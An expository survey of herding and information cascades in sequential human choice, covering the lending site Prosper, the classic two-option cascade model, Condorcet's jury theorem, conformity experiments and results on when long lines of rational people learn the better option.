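# Herding and social influence in large-scale sequential decisions

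## What herding in sequential choice is, and how a crowd's choice is judged

Herding occurs when many people choose one after another, see something of what earlier people chose, and converge on the same option. Economists, psychologists and sociologists study it in lending, restaurant orders, music downloads, product ratings and the spread of new technology. It matters mainly because a crowd sometimes settles on an option that is not the best available, even when its members together have enough evidence to find the best.

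Prosper, an American website where individuals lend small sums to strangers, shows how herding can arise. Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023), in *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, studied its loans from 2005 to 2008. Borrowers asked for between $1,000 and $25,000 and explained in writing what the money was for. Lenders who opened a listing saw the borrower's credit grade, debt-to-income ratio and home ownership status. They also saw the five most recent contributions from other lenders, and could click on a name to see that person's lending history. The average funded listing drew 134 contributions of about $80 each. The hundredth lender could assess the borrower's details or assume that the previous ninety-nine had done so, though many of them may have made the same assumption.

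In a *sequential choice*, people choose one at a time, and later people can learn something about what earlier people chose. Each person may also have a *private signal*, which is evidence about the options that others cannot see. A lender who once ran a bakery, for instance, can judge a baker's business plan better than lenders who rely on the credit grade. The *signal accuracy*, written *p*, is the probability that one person's private signal points to the better option. *Social information* is what a person learns from others' choices, ratings or popularity counts. An outsider who saw only the earlier choices could still estimate how likely each option is to be best, and economists call that estimate the *public belief*. *Social influence* is the broadest term and covers any effect of others' visible choices on a person's own, whatever the reason.

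### Herds and cascades

A *herd* is a run of people who all make the same choice from some point on. In an *information cascade*, each person's best choice does not depend on their private signal. A wrong herd, in which people settle on an option that is not the best available, can form with or without a cascade.

The word "cascade" in this sense goes back to *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Its example is a manuscript submitted to one academic journal after another. A referee at the second journal who hears that the first journal rejected it will lean a little towards rejection, because the first referee presumably saw something wrong. A referee at the third journal hears of two rejections and leans further. If two rejections outweigh anything a single reading could reveal, the third referee rejects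 the manuscript however good it looks, and is in a cascade. An editor at a fourth journal then learns nothing from the third rejection beyond what the first two already showed.

Runs of identical choices also occur without any cascade. If five people each have a signal that is right 70% of the time, and none of them can see the others, there is a 17% chance that all five choose the same option. Conversely, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that a cascade can involve just one person. The next in line may have better evidence, follow it, and end the run.

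*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) proves that in some settings a lasting herd must form even though nobody is ever in a cascade. Each person in the herd would still choose differently if they received a strong enough private signal, but private signals become less and less likely to be strong enough, and after some point none is.

A record of who chose what can therefore show that a herd formed, but not whether a cascade did. Researchers need to know what people believed, or what evidence they held, to tell the two apart, which is one reason they run laboratory experiments. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) separated the two by having subjects report their beliefs as well as make choices.

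Some writers use "herding" differently. Abhijit Banerjee, who published a similar model in the same year as the 1992 cascade paper, used it for roughly what others call a cascade. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, uses it for a crowd's failure to learn which action is right, whether or not everyone ends up doing the same thing.

### Why people follow others

The most obvious reason to follow other people is that they may know something. In the 1950s, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called this informational influence and distinguished it from normative influence, the pull to meet other people's expectations. The two commonly act together, and in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard tried to vary one while holding the other constant.

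They asked students to say which of three lines matched a given line. The task was easy, but on most trials the other participants, who were working for the experimenters, gave the same wrong answer. Some students answered aloud, face to face with these accomplices, and copied the wrong answer 7.1 times on average over the two series of trials. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. They copied the wrong answer 5.9 times on average. In a third condition, students also sat behind partitions but were told that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. They copied the wrong answer 12.5 times on average. The other participants' answers were no better as evidence than before, but the students now belonged to a team, and seven of the fifteen mentioned, without being asked, a feeling of obligation to it.

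The 5.9 errors students made behind partitions probably reflect some wish to fit in as well as learning, since many of those students had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

People may also gain from making the same choice as others, apart from any information that choice reveals. Drivers are better off on the side of the road that everyone else uses, and a video format is more useful when many people own it. The lending site Prosper returned all contributions if a listing failed to reach its target, so a lender had reason to prefer listings that other lenders would also support, even with no view about which borrower was more reliable. Reputation can have a similar effect, since a manager may copy a colleague's decision to look competent.

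Finally, people may choose a popular option because they notice it, since nobody considers everything on a long menu or a website with thousands of items. Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, separated this effect from learning in a Beijing restaurant chain whose menu held about sixty hot dishes. In five branches, some tables received a plaque naming the previous week's five best-selling dishes. In four other branches, some tables received a plaque naming five "sample dishes", which included the three best sellers but did not identify them as such. The ranking raised demand for the top five by 13 to 18 percent, while the sample plaque had no significant effect. In the version published in 2009, the range was 13 to 20 percent.

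So in that restaurant, information about popularity changed what people ordered, while merely mentioning a dish had little effect. The experiment did not test whether a wish to fit in also played a part, but its designers argued that this was unlikely because diners never met the previous week's customers. The result may not apply to websites that sort items by popularity. Diners who see a plaque can still see the rest of the menu, but website users may never see an item far down a ranked page.

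People can also act alike without influencing one another. If fifty lenders all favour a borrower with an excellent credit grade, they may each be responding to the grade. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) draws this distinction for stock markets, where traders may infer something from one another's trades or may merely face the same news and constraints. The two are hard to separate by looking only at the trades.

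The reasons people herd differ in how long their effects should last. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that sanctions, shared benefits and a taste for conformity all produce rigid agreement, which grows more secure as more people join. A cascade, by contrast, rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of new information can overturn it. The reasons also differ in how they affect accuracy, since learning is the only one that involves trying to pick the better option.

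### The benchmark: people who vote independently

To say that social information made a crowd better or worse, one needs to know how well the crowd would have done without it. The usual yardstick comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who in 1785 worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose that there are two options, one of which is correct, and that each of *n* voters (an odd number) picks the correct one with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every number of correct votes *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, of

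C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

With *p* = 0.7, one voter is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote is right 78% of the time among three voters, 92% among eleven and 98% among twenty-five. Larger groups do better here because independent errors rarely coincide. For a majority of eleven voters to be wrong, at least six must make the same mistake separately. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Larger groups do worse if *p* is below one half, as Owen, Grofman and Feld set out. When eleven voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

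This standard is demanding. Mann (2023) notes in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* that no other way of combining anonymous yes-or-no votes does better when the two options are equally likely beforehand and the signals for each are equally reliable. Groups choosing in sequence tend to fall short of it because people who see earlier choices no longer choose independently. In the extreme case, ten people copy the first, and the majority of eleven reflects only one person's opinion.

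*Independent accuracy* is the share of people who choose correctly when they see no one else's choice. *Individual accuracy* is the share of all choices that are correct. *Collective accuracy* is the share of groups whose majority is correct. The table gives all three for groups of eleven in which each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, so independent accuracy is 70% throughout.

| How the eleven people choose | Individual accuracy | Collective accuracy |
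|---|---|---|
| Each follows only their own signal | 70% | 92% |
| Everyone copies the first person | 70% | 70% |
| Each sees all earlier choices and weighs them correctly against their own signal | 80% | 84% |

The last row follows from the simplest cascade model, in which people follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. Compared with the top row, individuals do better because they see what others chose, but the majority does worse. Among independent voters, wrong choices are scattered, so about 90% of groups contain between one and five of them and are still right overall. When people follow one another, there are fewer wrong choices, but they are concentrated in groups where nearly everyone is wrong. Mann found the same pattern in a model with twenty-five people and a somewhat different kind of signal. The most common outcome was that all twenty-five chose correctly,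 and the next peak was at none choosing correctly.

Which measure matters depends on who bears the result. A diner's bad choice of dish affects only that diner, so individual accuracy is the natural measure for diners. A jury delivers a single verdict that affects the defendant, so verdict accuracy matters more, and it can fall even when jurors are right more often on average.

### What counts as the best option

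All these measures assume that someone can say which option was correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind Condorcet's result. Researchers on herding have used three different standards to decide which option was correct.

The clearest standard for judging a crowd's choice is a factually correct answer. In the Deutsch and Gerard experiment, one of the lines matched the reference line, and the experimenters knew which. With such a standard, researchers can calculate exactly how often a crowd is wrong and how well its members would have done on their own. But tasks with a correct answer tend to be artificial, with little at stake.

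Other studies judge a herd by a later outcome. Dambanemuya and colleagues judge a herd of lenders by whether the borrower repaid, and adopt from earlier work the terms "rational herding" for herds that end in repayment and "irrational herding" for those that end in default. This standard has the strong advantage of measuring what lenders care about, but repayment is a noisy guide to the quality of a decision. A sound borrower can lose a job, and a risky loan can be a reasonable purchase at a high enough interest rate (first-time borrowers on Prosper paid from about 7% to 36%). Listings that never reached their target have no repayment outcome, so the standard can be used to identify bad loans that a herd backed but not good ones that it passed over. The labels can also mislead, because people who reason well from what they see can still end up together on the wrong option.

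Songs, films and dishes often have no correct answer or later outcome against which to judge a crowd's choice. Researchers instead compare it with what most people would choose unaided. They have one group choose without seeing anyone else's choices and use that group's ranking as the measure of quality. Cai and colleagues recount that Salganik, Dodds and Watts used this kind of design in an artificial music market, where some participants saw what earlier ones had downloaded and others did not.

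Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to treat the majority's unaided choice as a proxy for quality, provided that people choosing alone are right more often than wrong. If a shared misconception makes them wrong more often than right, the unaided majority is probably wrong too, and a herd that departs from it may choose better. Unaided choice also leaves out what people gain from choosing the same thing. Part of the pleasure of a popular song is that one's friends know it too, and a listener choosing alone cannot take that into account.

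## Theory: how rational people come to herd on the wrong option

People choosing one after another can settle on the worse of two options even when each reasons correctly and cares only about choosing well. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed this with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Banerjee's model leads to a similar conclusion for people choosing from a continuous range of options.

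### The two-option model

There are two options, H and L, and each is equally likely at the outset to be the better one. People choose in a fixed order. Each person has a private signal and sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. Every signal has the same accuracy *p*, which is above one half. Nobody benefits from agreeing with anyone else, and everybody knows that the others reason just as carefully.

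The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. Everyone later in the line can work out what that signal was.

Suppose the first person chose H. A second person with a signal for H also chooses H. A second person with a signal for L has equally strong evidence for each option. In the model, anyone in that position tosses a coin.

If the first two people both chose H, the third knows that the first signal pointed to H. The second signal probably did too, although it may have pointed to L and the coin come down for H. If the third person's own signal points to L, it cancels the first person's signal, but the second person's choice still slightly favours H. The probability that H is better is then (1 + *p*)/3, which is 57% when *p* is 0.7. The third person therefore chooses H whichever signal they have, and is in an information cascade. The fourth person realises that the third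 would have chosen H regardless, learns nothing from that choice, and so faces the same decision as the third, as does everyone after that.

If the first two people chose differently, their signals must have differed. Those signals cancel out, so the third person is in the same position as the first. The Ohio State University lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side is two points ahead.

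Each person's choice depends only on their own signal and the lead, which is the number of earlier people who chose H minus the number who chose L. Each signal for H multiplies the odds in favour of H by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each signal for L divides them by the same amount, so equal numbers cancel out. When the lead is zero, people follow their own signal. When it is one, they choose H on a signal for H and toss a coin on a signal for L. When it is two, they choose H whatever their signal. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats the lead as a random walk that starts at zero, moves one step with each choice, and leads to a cascade once it reaches +2 or −2.

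Someone who sees only running totals, such as sales figures, therefore knows as much as someone who watched every choice. A lead of two thousand is no better evidence for H than a lead of two, because once the lead reaches two, everyone else joins in anyway.

### How often the crowd ends up right

Suppose that H is the better option. The first person chooses H with probability *p*. The second then chooses H either because of a signal for H, with probability *p*, or because of a signal for L and a favourable coin toss, with probability (1 − *p*)/2. Both therefore choose H with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2. By the same reasoning, both choose L with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise they split, and the next two people start afresh with the same odds. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on H is the first of these probabilities divided by the sum of the two:

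*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

This comes to about 63% when *p* is 0.6 and 75% when *p* is 0.7. The public belief also stops changing at this value. When *p* is 0.7, two choices of H raise the public belief in H to 75%, and it stays there however many people follow. One person's signal alone would raise it to 70%.

The coin toss lowers these figures. In a later version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead assume that people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, the same assumption used in the earlier table for groups of eleven. The first two choices then reveal both signals, and the probability of a correct cascade rises to *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The table below compares both versions with a majority vote among eleven people who choose independently.

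| Signal accuracy (*p*) | Long line, ties settled by coin | Long line, ties settled by own signal | Independent majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

However long the line is, it is right less often than a majority vote of eleven independent voters. Under the coin-toss rule, it does worse than even three voters, whose majority is right 78% of the time when *p* is 0.7.

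This happens because cascades start early. The probability that none has begun after an even number *n* of people is (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2). With *p* at 0.7, that is 21% after two people and 4% after four. Weak signals delay a cascade only slightly. If signals are barely better than chance, a cascade has still begun after two people 75% of the time, and the probability that none has begun after ten is under 0.1%. Yet pooling evidence would help most when signals are weak. If a thousand people each have a signal that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time if they choose independently, but people choosing in sequence settle on the better option only 57% of the time.

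People would not stay stuck on the wrong option if they could see one another's signals. Until a cascade begins, people who see signals make the same choices as people who see only choices. After that, those who see signals keep learning from each new one, so a long enough run of contrary signals changes their choices, and people far down the line are almost certain to be right. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure how much of this possible gain in accuracy people get from seeing choices alone. With *p* at 0.7, seeing choices raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, which is 18% of the way to certainty. The share is close to zero for very weak signals and never reaches half.

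The people in the line are choosing rationally. The third person is slightly more likely to be right by ignoring a signal for L than by following it. Following it would give useful evidence to everyone behind, but the model assumes that people consider only their own results.

### The same evidence in a different order

If the first four signals are H, H, L, L, everyone chooses H, but if the same four arrive as L, L, H, H, everyone chooses L. The outcome is *path dependent*, meaning it depends on the order of events as well as on the events themselves. With *p* at 0.7, 19.5% of lines settle permanently on the wrong option after only the first two people have chosen.

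Separate crowds facing the same choice should therefore often settle on different options, even though the people within each crowd agree. Two lines with *p* at 0.7 settle on different options 37% of the time. The 1992 paper offers tonsillectomy as a possible example. In England in 1938, surgeons in some regions removed tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times that rate. Investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. That pattern fits the model, but it would also arise if doctors in each region had trained under the same teachers or followed the same senior colleague for the sake of their careers.

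### Why a little news can break a cascade

Cascades in the model are *fragile*, meaning that a little news can break them. Suppose that a crowd with *p* at 0.7 has settled on H, and that public evidence then appears in favour of L. If that evidence is right more than 57% of the time, the next person with a private signal for L will choose L, so the evidence can be weaker than a single private signal. Choices then depend on private signals again, and two signals for L in a row can switch the line to L. A late arrival with unusually good evidence can break a cascade in the same way.

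Occasional news also helps the crowd in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how many crowds are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person when *p* is 0.75 and public signals, each as accurate as a private one, arrive at random. The share is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

The paper's historical illustrations are weaker than its calculation. Between 1928 and 1941, farmers in Iowa took nine years on average to go from first hearing of hybrid corn to planting it, and the paper suggests that new evidence about the seed ended a cascade of rejection. But farmers could see their neighbours' harvests as well as their choice of seed, so they had far more information than people in the model. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947,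 then fell to 3% in 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse, and people give up things they have tried and disliked whether or not they were in a cascade.

### When better information makes the crowd worse

Suppose that the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second person copies the first even when their own signal disagrees, because the first person's choice is slightly better evidence. Everyone after them does the same, so they are all right 71% of the time. If the first person's signal were instead right 69% of the time, the second person would follow their own signal, and later people could infer both signals from the first two choices. People far down the line would be right about 80% of the time. Everyone from the third person on therefore does better when the first person is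 slightly less well informed than the rest.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a first mover a fashion leader, and think it plausible that the best-informed people tend to go first. If people could choose when to act, each would like to wait and learn from the others, but those who already know the most would gain the least from waiting. A better-informed first mover does harm only when the advantage is small, since a first person who is always right leads everyone to the better option.

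Public news that arrives before anyone has chosen can cause the same harm. If it is slightly more accurate than a private signal, everyone follows it, and their choices reveal nothing about their own signals. The 1992 paper also gives an example in which news that is right only 51% of the time does harm. Adopting a product costs 0.555 and pays 1 if the product is good, and a private signal can be low, middling or high. Without the news, the first person rejects the product only on a low signal, so the second person can infer that signal from a rejection. Slightly unfavourable news leads the first person to reject on a middling signal too, so the second person can no longer tell which of the two signals led to a rejection. The second person's expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311, even though they have also seen the news.

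The paper therefore concludes that health authorities should hesitate before publicising sketchy findings, such as early reports on the benefits of oat bran. But once a cascade has begun, people's choices reveal no new information. News cannot make those choices any less informative, so it can only help people who have yet to choose. Strong evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to help at any time.

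Rewarding people for finding proof can also make wrong cascades more likely. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who can each pay for a public test after seeing their private signal. A successful test proves that one option, H, is better than the other, L, and earns the person who ran it a bounty. The test can fail even when H is better. In one version of the model, testing eliminates wrong cascades when L is better but makes them more likely when H is better. Someone with a favourable signal, who would otherwise have chosen H and started a correct cascade, runs the test instead. If it fails, later people may abandon H. A larger bounty can raise both the probability of proof and the probability that the crowd wrongly abandons H.

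### Fads

In the 1992 paper's account of fads, the better option may change, and that possibility alone can upset a cascade. The first hundred people choose as before, with *p* at 0.9. Just before the 101st person chooses, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random. Half of these redraws give the same option, so the better option changes only 5% of the time, and nobody sees whether it has.

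By then the crowd is almost certainly in a cascade, which has a 94% chance of being correct. The possibility of a redraw lowers the public belief in the crowd's option to 89.6%, just under the 90% accuracy of a single private signal. The 101st person therefore follows their own signal, and so does the 102nd if the 101st chose against the crowd. If both signals go against the crowd, a new cascade begins on the other option. This happens 9.35% of the time, almost twice as often as the better option changes. The true rate of reversal is higher because this figure leaves out slower reversals.

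Most such swings are improvements, although the paper calls them whimsical. Of the 9.35 percentage points, about 3.8 come from the crowd following a real change, and about 4.7 from the crowd correcting a wrong cascade when nothing had changed. Only about 0.9 come from the crowd leaving the better option. The result also depends on the numbers in the example. With *p* at 0.7, the chance of a redraw would have to exceed 21% for the next person's signal to affect their choice, so a 10% chance would leave the cascade intact.

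*Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) studies a model in which the better option can switch before every choice, with the same small probability each time. Cascades still form, but what people infer from old choices gradually goes out of date, and eventually someone goes back to following their own signal. Huang proves that choices change less often than private signals but more often than the better option does. If the better option switches once every 100 people on average and signals are right 80% of the time, signals change about every three people, and choices change at least once every 44 people on average.

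### The overconfident person who helps the rest

People who trust their own judgement too much give others more to learn from. Suppose that the second person in the original model wrongly believes that their signal is slightly better than everyone else's, and that the others know about this error. When that signal conflicts with the first choice, the second person follows it instead of tossing a coin, so the first two choices reveal both signals. With *p* at 0.7, the probability that the crowd ends up right rises from 75% to 81%. This gain is exactly as large as the gain from seeing earlier choices at all.

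The error doesn't lower the second person's chance of choosing correctly, because the two options were equally likely to be right when they chose. Someone who goes against an established cascade does lower their own chance. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people persist because groups benefit from them, even though they die off faster from making more mistakes. A group does best with some overconfident members, but not too many.

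*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) studies people who decide in sequence, some of whom ignore everyone else and act only on their own signals. How many of these independents is too many depends on the size of the group. Later people cannot identify the independents, but they can count how often somebody departs from the consensus. If each signal has a probability *p* = 0.7 of being correct, 70% of independents depart from a wrong cascade and only 30% from a correct one, so frequent departures are evidence that the crowd is wrong.

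If independents keep appearing at a constant rate, they go on making mistakes forever. If they become rare too quickly, a wrong cascade can last. It is best to make the probability that the person in position *t* is independent proportional to 1/*t*, and the probability of a wrong choice then shrinks at the same rate. The number of independents needed grows so slowly that a line of a million people needs only about twice as many as a line of a thousand. Independents must disregard others' choices completely because, as Peres and colleagues note, a wrong cascade can still last forever if they only give their own signals some extra weight.

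Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, find a related benefit when everyone reads their own private signal correctly but slightly underrates how informative other people's are. In their model, where private signals can be arbitrarily strong, this mild condescension keeps the expected number of wrong choices finite, even in an endless line and even when very strong signals are extremely rare. Each person chooses less well than they could, but those behind learn more from the choice. If people underrate others too much, no herd forms and some keep choosing wrongly, while if they overrate others, wrong herds can last.

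### What the result depends on

The two-option model is a special case. Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove that a cascade eventually begins with any finite number of possible signals, provided no signal is conclusive, higher signals always mean better news, and the options are never exactly equal in value. If no cascade ever began, every choice would reveal something about a private signal, and after enough choices later people would be nearly certain which option was better. One more signal could not sway them, so they would ignore their own signals and a cascade would begin.

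This argument fails if some people occasionally receive signals of unlimited strength, because no amount of earlier agreement can outweigh all such signals. It also depends on choices being coarse, so that a person who has to pick H or L cannot show how confident they are. If people instead announced how likely they thought H was to be better, each announcement would reveal the speaker's signal, and the crowd would learn as much as if signals were public.

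People in the model also see what others chose but not how it turned out, whereas diners who read restaurant reviews learn both. Everyone in the model wants the same thing, but someone with unusual tastes learns less from others' choices. The cost of choosing an option in the model stays fixed however many people choose it. In a stock market, buying pushes up the price, which makes joining the herd more expensive, and the 1992 paper notes that its model does not directly cover that case.

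The prediction of fragility depends most on people understanding how others reason. The fourth person has to realise that the third was copying, so the third choice adds no information. Someone who counts every choice as fresh evidence will grow more confident as one option's lead grows, and a small piece of contrary news will not change their mind. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason like the model's fourth person.

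## Theory: when a long line of rational people finds the best option

Whether a long line of rational people must end up choosing the better option depends on how strong private signals can be. Smith and Sørensen proved this, in the version of their paper published in 2000, for a choice between two options when everyone sees all earlier choices. If some signals can be arbitrarily strong, people eventually abandon any wrong herd, but if signal strength is limited, a wrong herd can last forever.

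Economists call signals *bounded* if there is a limit to how sure one signal can make an undecided person, and *unbounded* if there is no limit. The signals in the two-option model are bounded, since with *p* at 0.7 nobody's own evidence can make them more than 70% sure. With unbounded signals, someone in the line will occasionally be 99% or 99.99% sure, although no signal is conclusive.

### Why one dissenter can overturn a long herd

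Bikhchandani and colleagues give a simple example of unbounded signals. Each person privately draws a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are more common if H is better and low numbers if L is better, in such proportions that an undecided person who draws 0.8 should be 80% sure of H, and one who draws 0.01 should be 99% sure of L. A person who relies only on their own draw is right 75% of the time.

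The first person chooses H if their draw is above 0.5, and this choice raises the odds in favour of H from even to 3 to 1. Each further choice of H in an unbroken run adds two to the odds, so after 49 such choices they stand at 99 to 1. The fiftieth person will then choose L only if they draw a number below 0.01. The chance of that is 1.99% if L is better and 0.01% if H is better. A choice of L is therefore 199 times as likely if L is better, and it would lower the public belief in H from 99% to 33%.

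A single choice of L lowers the public belief in H to about one third, whether it follows ten choices of H or ten thousand. The dissenter knew everything that the public knew, had a private signal as well, and still chose L. Anyone who has only the public record should therefore now prefer L too, a result called the overturning principle.

In this example, a wrong herd is certain to break eventually, because each new person has some chance of breaking it and that chance shrinks slowly. When L is better, the probability that the first ten people all choose H is 3.1%. For the first hundred it is 0.3%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more people choose. A correct herd can last because the chance of a misleading signal strong enough to break it shrinks much faster. When H is better, there is a 64% chance that everyone chooses H.

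The survey's example of bounded signals uses the same range of draws with a milder tilt, so that even the most extreme draw makes an undecided person only 75% sure. An unbroken run of H now raises the public belief to 62.5%, 68%, 71% and so on, approaching 75% without reaching it. The chance of a signal strong enough to break the run falls so fast that in many lines nobody receives one. The public belief in each line ends up close to either 75% or 25%, so a quarter of all lines settle permanently on the wrong option, even though nobody in them is ever in a cascade.

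### Finer choices

A cap on signal strength would not stop a crowd from learning if choices showed exactly how confident people were. Banerjee's 1992 model shows that they may not, even when people can choose from a continuous range of options. In the model, one point between 0 and 1 pays off and all the others pay nothing. Some people have no signal. The rest have a signal for one point, which is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. Suppose the first two people both choose 0.3. The second may have had no signal and copied the first, or may also have had a signal for 0.3. Two mistaken signals practically never match, so if both people had signals for 0.3, it must be right. A third person with a signal for 0.6 therefore has slightly better reason to choose 0.3 and does so. A fourth person who also has a signal for 0.6 cannot know about the third person's signal and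 chooses 0.3 too. If the two had compared signals, they would have known that the answer was 0.6.

The problem in this model is that people get no reward for a choice that is close to correct. If they did, a doubtful person might move part of the way from 0.3 towards 0.6, and others would learn of the doubt from that move.

Adding an option can even make a crowd worse off. In another example from the survey, the truth is either 0 or 1, signals are right 70% of the time, and people lose the square of the distance between their choice and the truth. If they can choose only 0 or 1, the first person follows their signal, with an expected loss of 0.3. The line eventually settles on the right answer 84% of the time, so people far down it lose about 0.16 on average. If they can also choose ½, the first person chooses it whatever their signal, because its loss is a certain 0.25. That choice reveals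 nothing about their signal, so everyone after them does the same and also loses 0.25.

The crowd gets close to the truth when there are enough options, but adding options doesn't always help. With the same signals, going from three evenly spaced options to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to under 0.2. If signals are right only 51% of the time, though, 49 options are no better than three, because people still herd at or near the middle.

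### How long "eventually" takes

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, compared how fast people learn from one another's choices and from one another's signals when signals are unbounded. They measured learning by the log odds that the public belief gives to the better option. When people see one another's signals, each signal adds the same amount to the log odds on average, so the log odds grow in proportion to the number of people. When people see only choices, the log odds always grow more slowly than that in the long run, because almost anyone would follow a long herd, so a choice that does so adds little information.

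How much more slowly evidence builds up depends on the signals. If they follow a normal distribution, the evidence grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. If each such signal is right 70% of the time when used alone, the paper's equations imply that an unbroken run of a thousand correct choices carries about as much evidence as seven or eight visible signals, and a run of a million about as much as eleven.

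When signals are normally distributed, every line eventually stops making mistakes, but the average position of the last mistake, taken over all possible lines, is infinite. Lines very rarely switch back and forth many times, but a few stay on the wrong option for so long that they make the average infinite. The average is finite when very strong signals are common enough.

In 2019, Rosenberg and Vieille found the exact condition for the expected number of wrong choices to be finite. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a person's signal, taken alone, puts the chance that H is better at *x* or less. For signals that treat H and L symmetrically, the condition is that

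∫₀¹ 1/*F*(*x*) d*x* < ∞.

The expected number of mistakes is infinite if *F*(*x*) is too small near zero, meaning that strong signals are too rare. If *F*(*x*) behaves like *x*^α near zero, the expected number is finite when α is below 1 and infinite otherwise. In the example of drawing a number between 0 and 1, α is 1, the smallest value for which the expected number of mistakes is infinite.

Even if the expected number of mistakes is infinite in an endless line, it can be small in a line of any realistic length. In the number-drawing example, the expected length of the opening run of wrong choices is about 2.3 in a line of a thousand people and 4.5 in a line of a million. Later runs of wrong choices add to the number of mistakes.

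A finite line of people may end before anyone arrives with a signal strong enough to correct a wrong herd. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is an expert who knows for certain which option is better, and everyone else has an ordinary signal with *p* = 0.7. An endless line is sure to find the better option eventually, since the first expert to arrive ends any wrong herd. But a line of 1,000 people will probably contain no expert, and about 22% of such lines still end on the wrong option, compared with 25% if there were no experts at all. The share is about 9% for lines of 10,000 and practically zero for lines of 100,000.

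Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as a matter of convenience, because no data could show whether strong signals are very rare or never occur. They add that if private signals take even a little money or effort to obtain, people eventually stop obtaining them, and learning stops whether signals are bounded or unbounded.

When the probability of strong signals falls as a power, like *x*^α above, controlling what people see cannot by itself cure slow learning. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) proved in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that if the expected number of mistakes is infinite when everyone sees all earlier choices, no rule for showing people more or less of the record makes it finite. People given precise information about earlier choices rely on it, so their own choices reveal little, while those given vague information reveal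 more but make more mistakes.

Subsidising the unpopular option works because it makes people more willing to act on a signal that contradicts the crowd. The subsidy must grow as the crowd becomes more confident, so the planner needs an unlimited budget to back the offers. But few people accept them, and Brandl and colleagues show that the amount paid out can be as small as the planner likes.

### More than two states of the world

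So far there have been only two possible states, one where H is better and one where L is. With three or more states, common kinds of signal no longer count as unbounded. Suppose that a share may be undervalued (state 1), fairly priced (state 2) or overvalued (state 3), and that each investor's signal is the number of the true state plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very low signal makes an investor almost sure of state 1 and a very high one almost sure of state 3, but no signal can make an investor almost sure of state 2. An investor who starts with all three equally likely can become at most 45% sure that the price is fair.

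Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, showed that such a crowd may still learn to choose correctly, depending on what its members want. In one example, buying is right in state 1 and wrong in states 2 and 3. If people herd into buying a fairly priced share, someone will eventually get a very high signal, wrongly conclude that the share is overvalued, and rightly decline to buy. The condition behind this, *excludability*, requires that for any two options, a single signal can make a person almost certain that one beats the other, whatever they believed before. The crowd can then learn even if nobody could identify the best option alone, because someone can always reject a wrong one.

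The condition fails for speculators who gain from buying in state 1, because the price will recover, and in state 3, because they can ride the bubble, but lose in state 2, when the price is fair. In Chen's example, buying gains 1 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1 in state 2, so an investor should hold back only when more than 50% sure of state 2. If the states start out equally likely, no investor ever becomes that sure, and everyone buys.

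These speculators can avoid wrong herds if they have a third option, selling a small amount, which pays more than buying in state 3 and less than the other options in every other state. Someone with a very high signal will then sell, which breaks the herd of buyers, and Chen proves that the crowd learns to choose correctly from any starting belief. This result depends on the shape of the noise. Under the Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided with a thicker upper tail, high signals are never overwhelming evidence against state 1, and wrong herds on buying are again possible from every starting belief that rules out none of the states.

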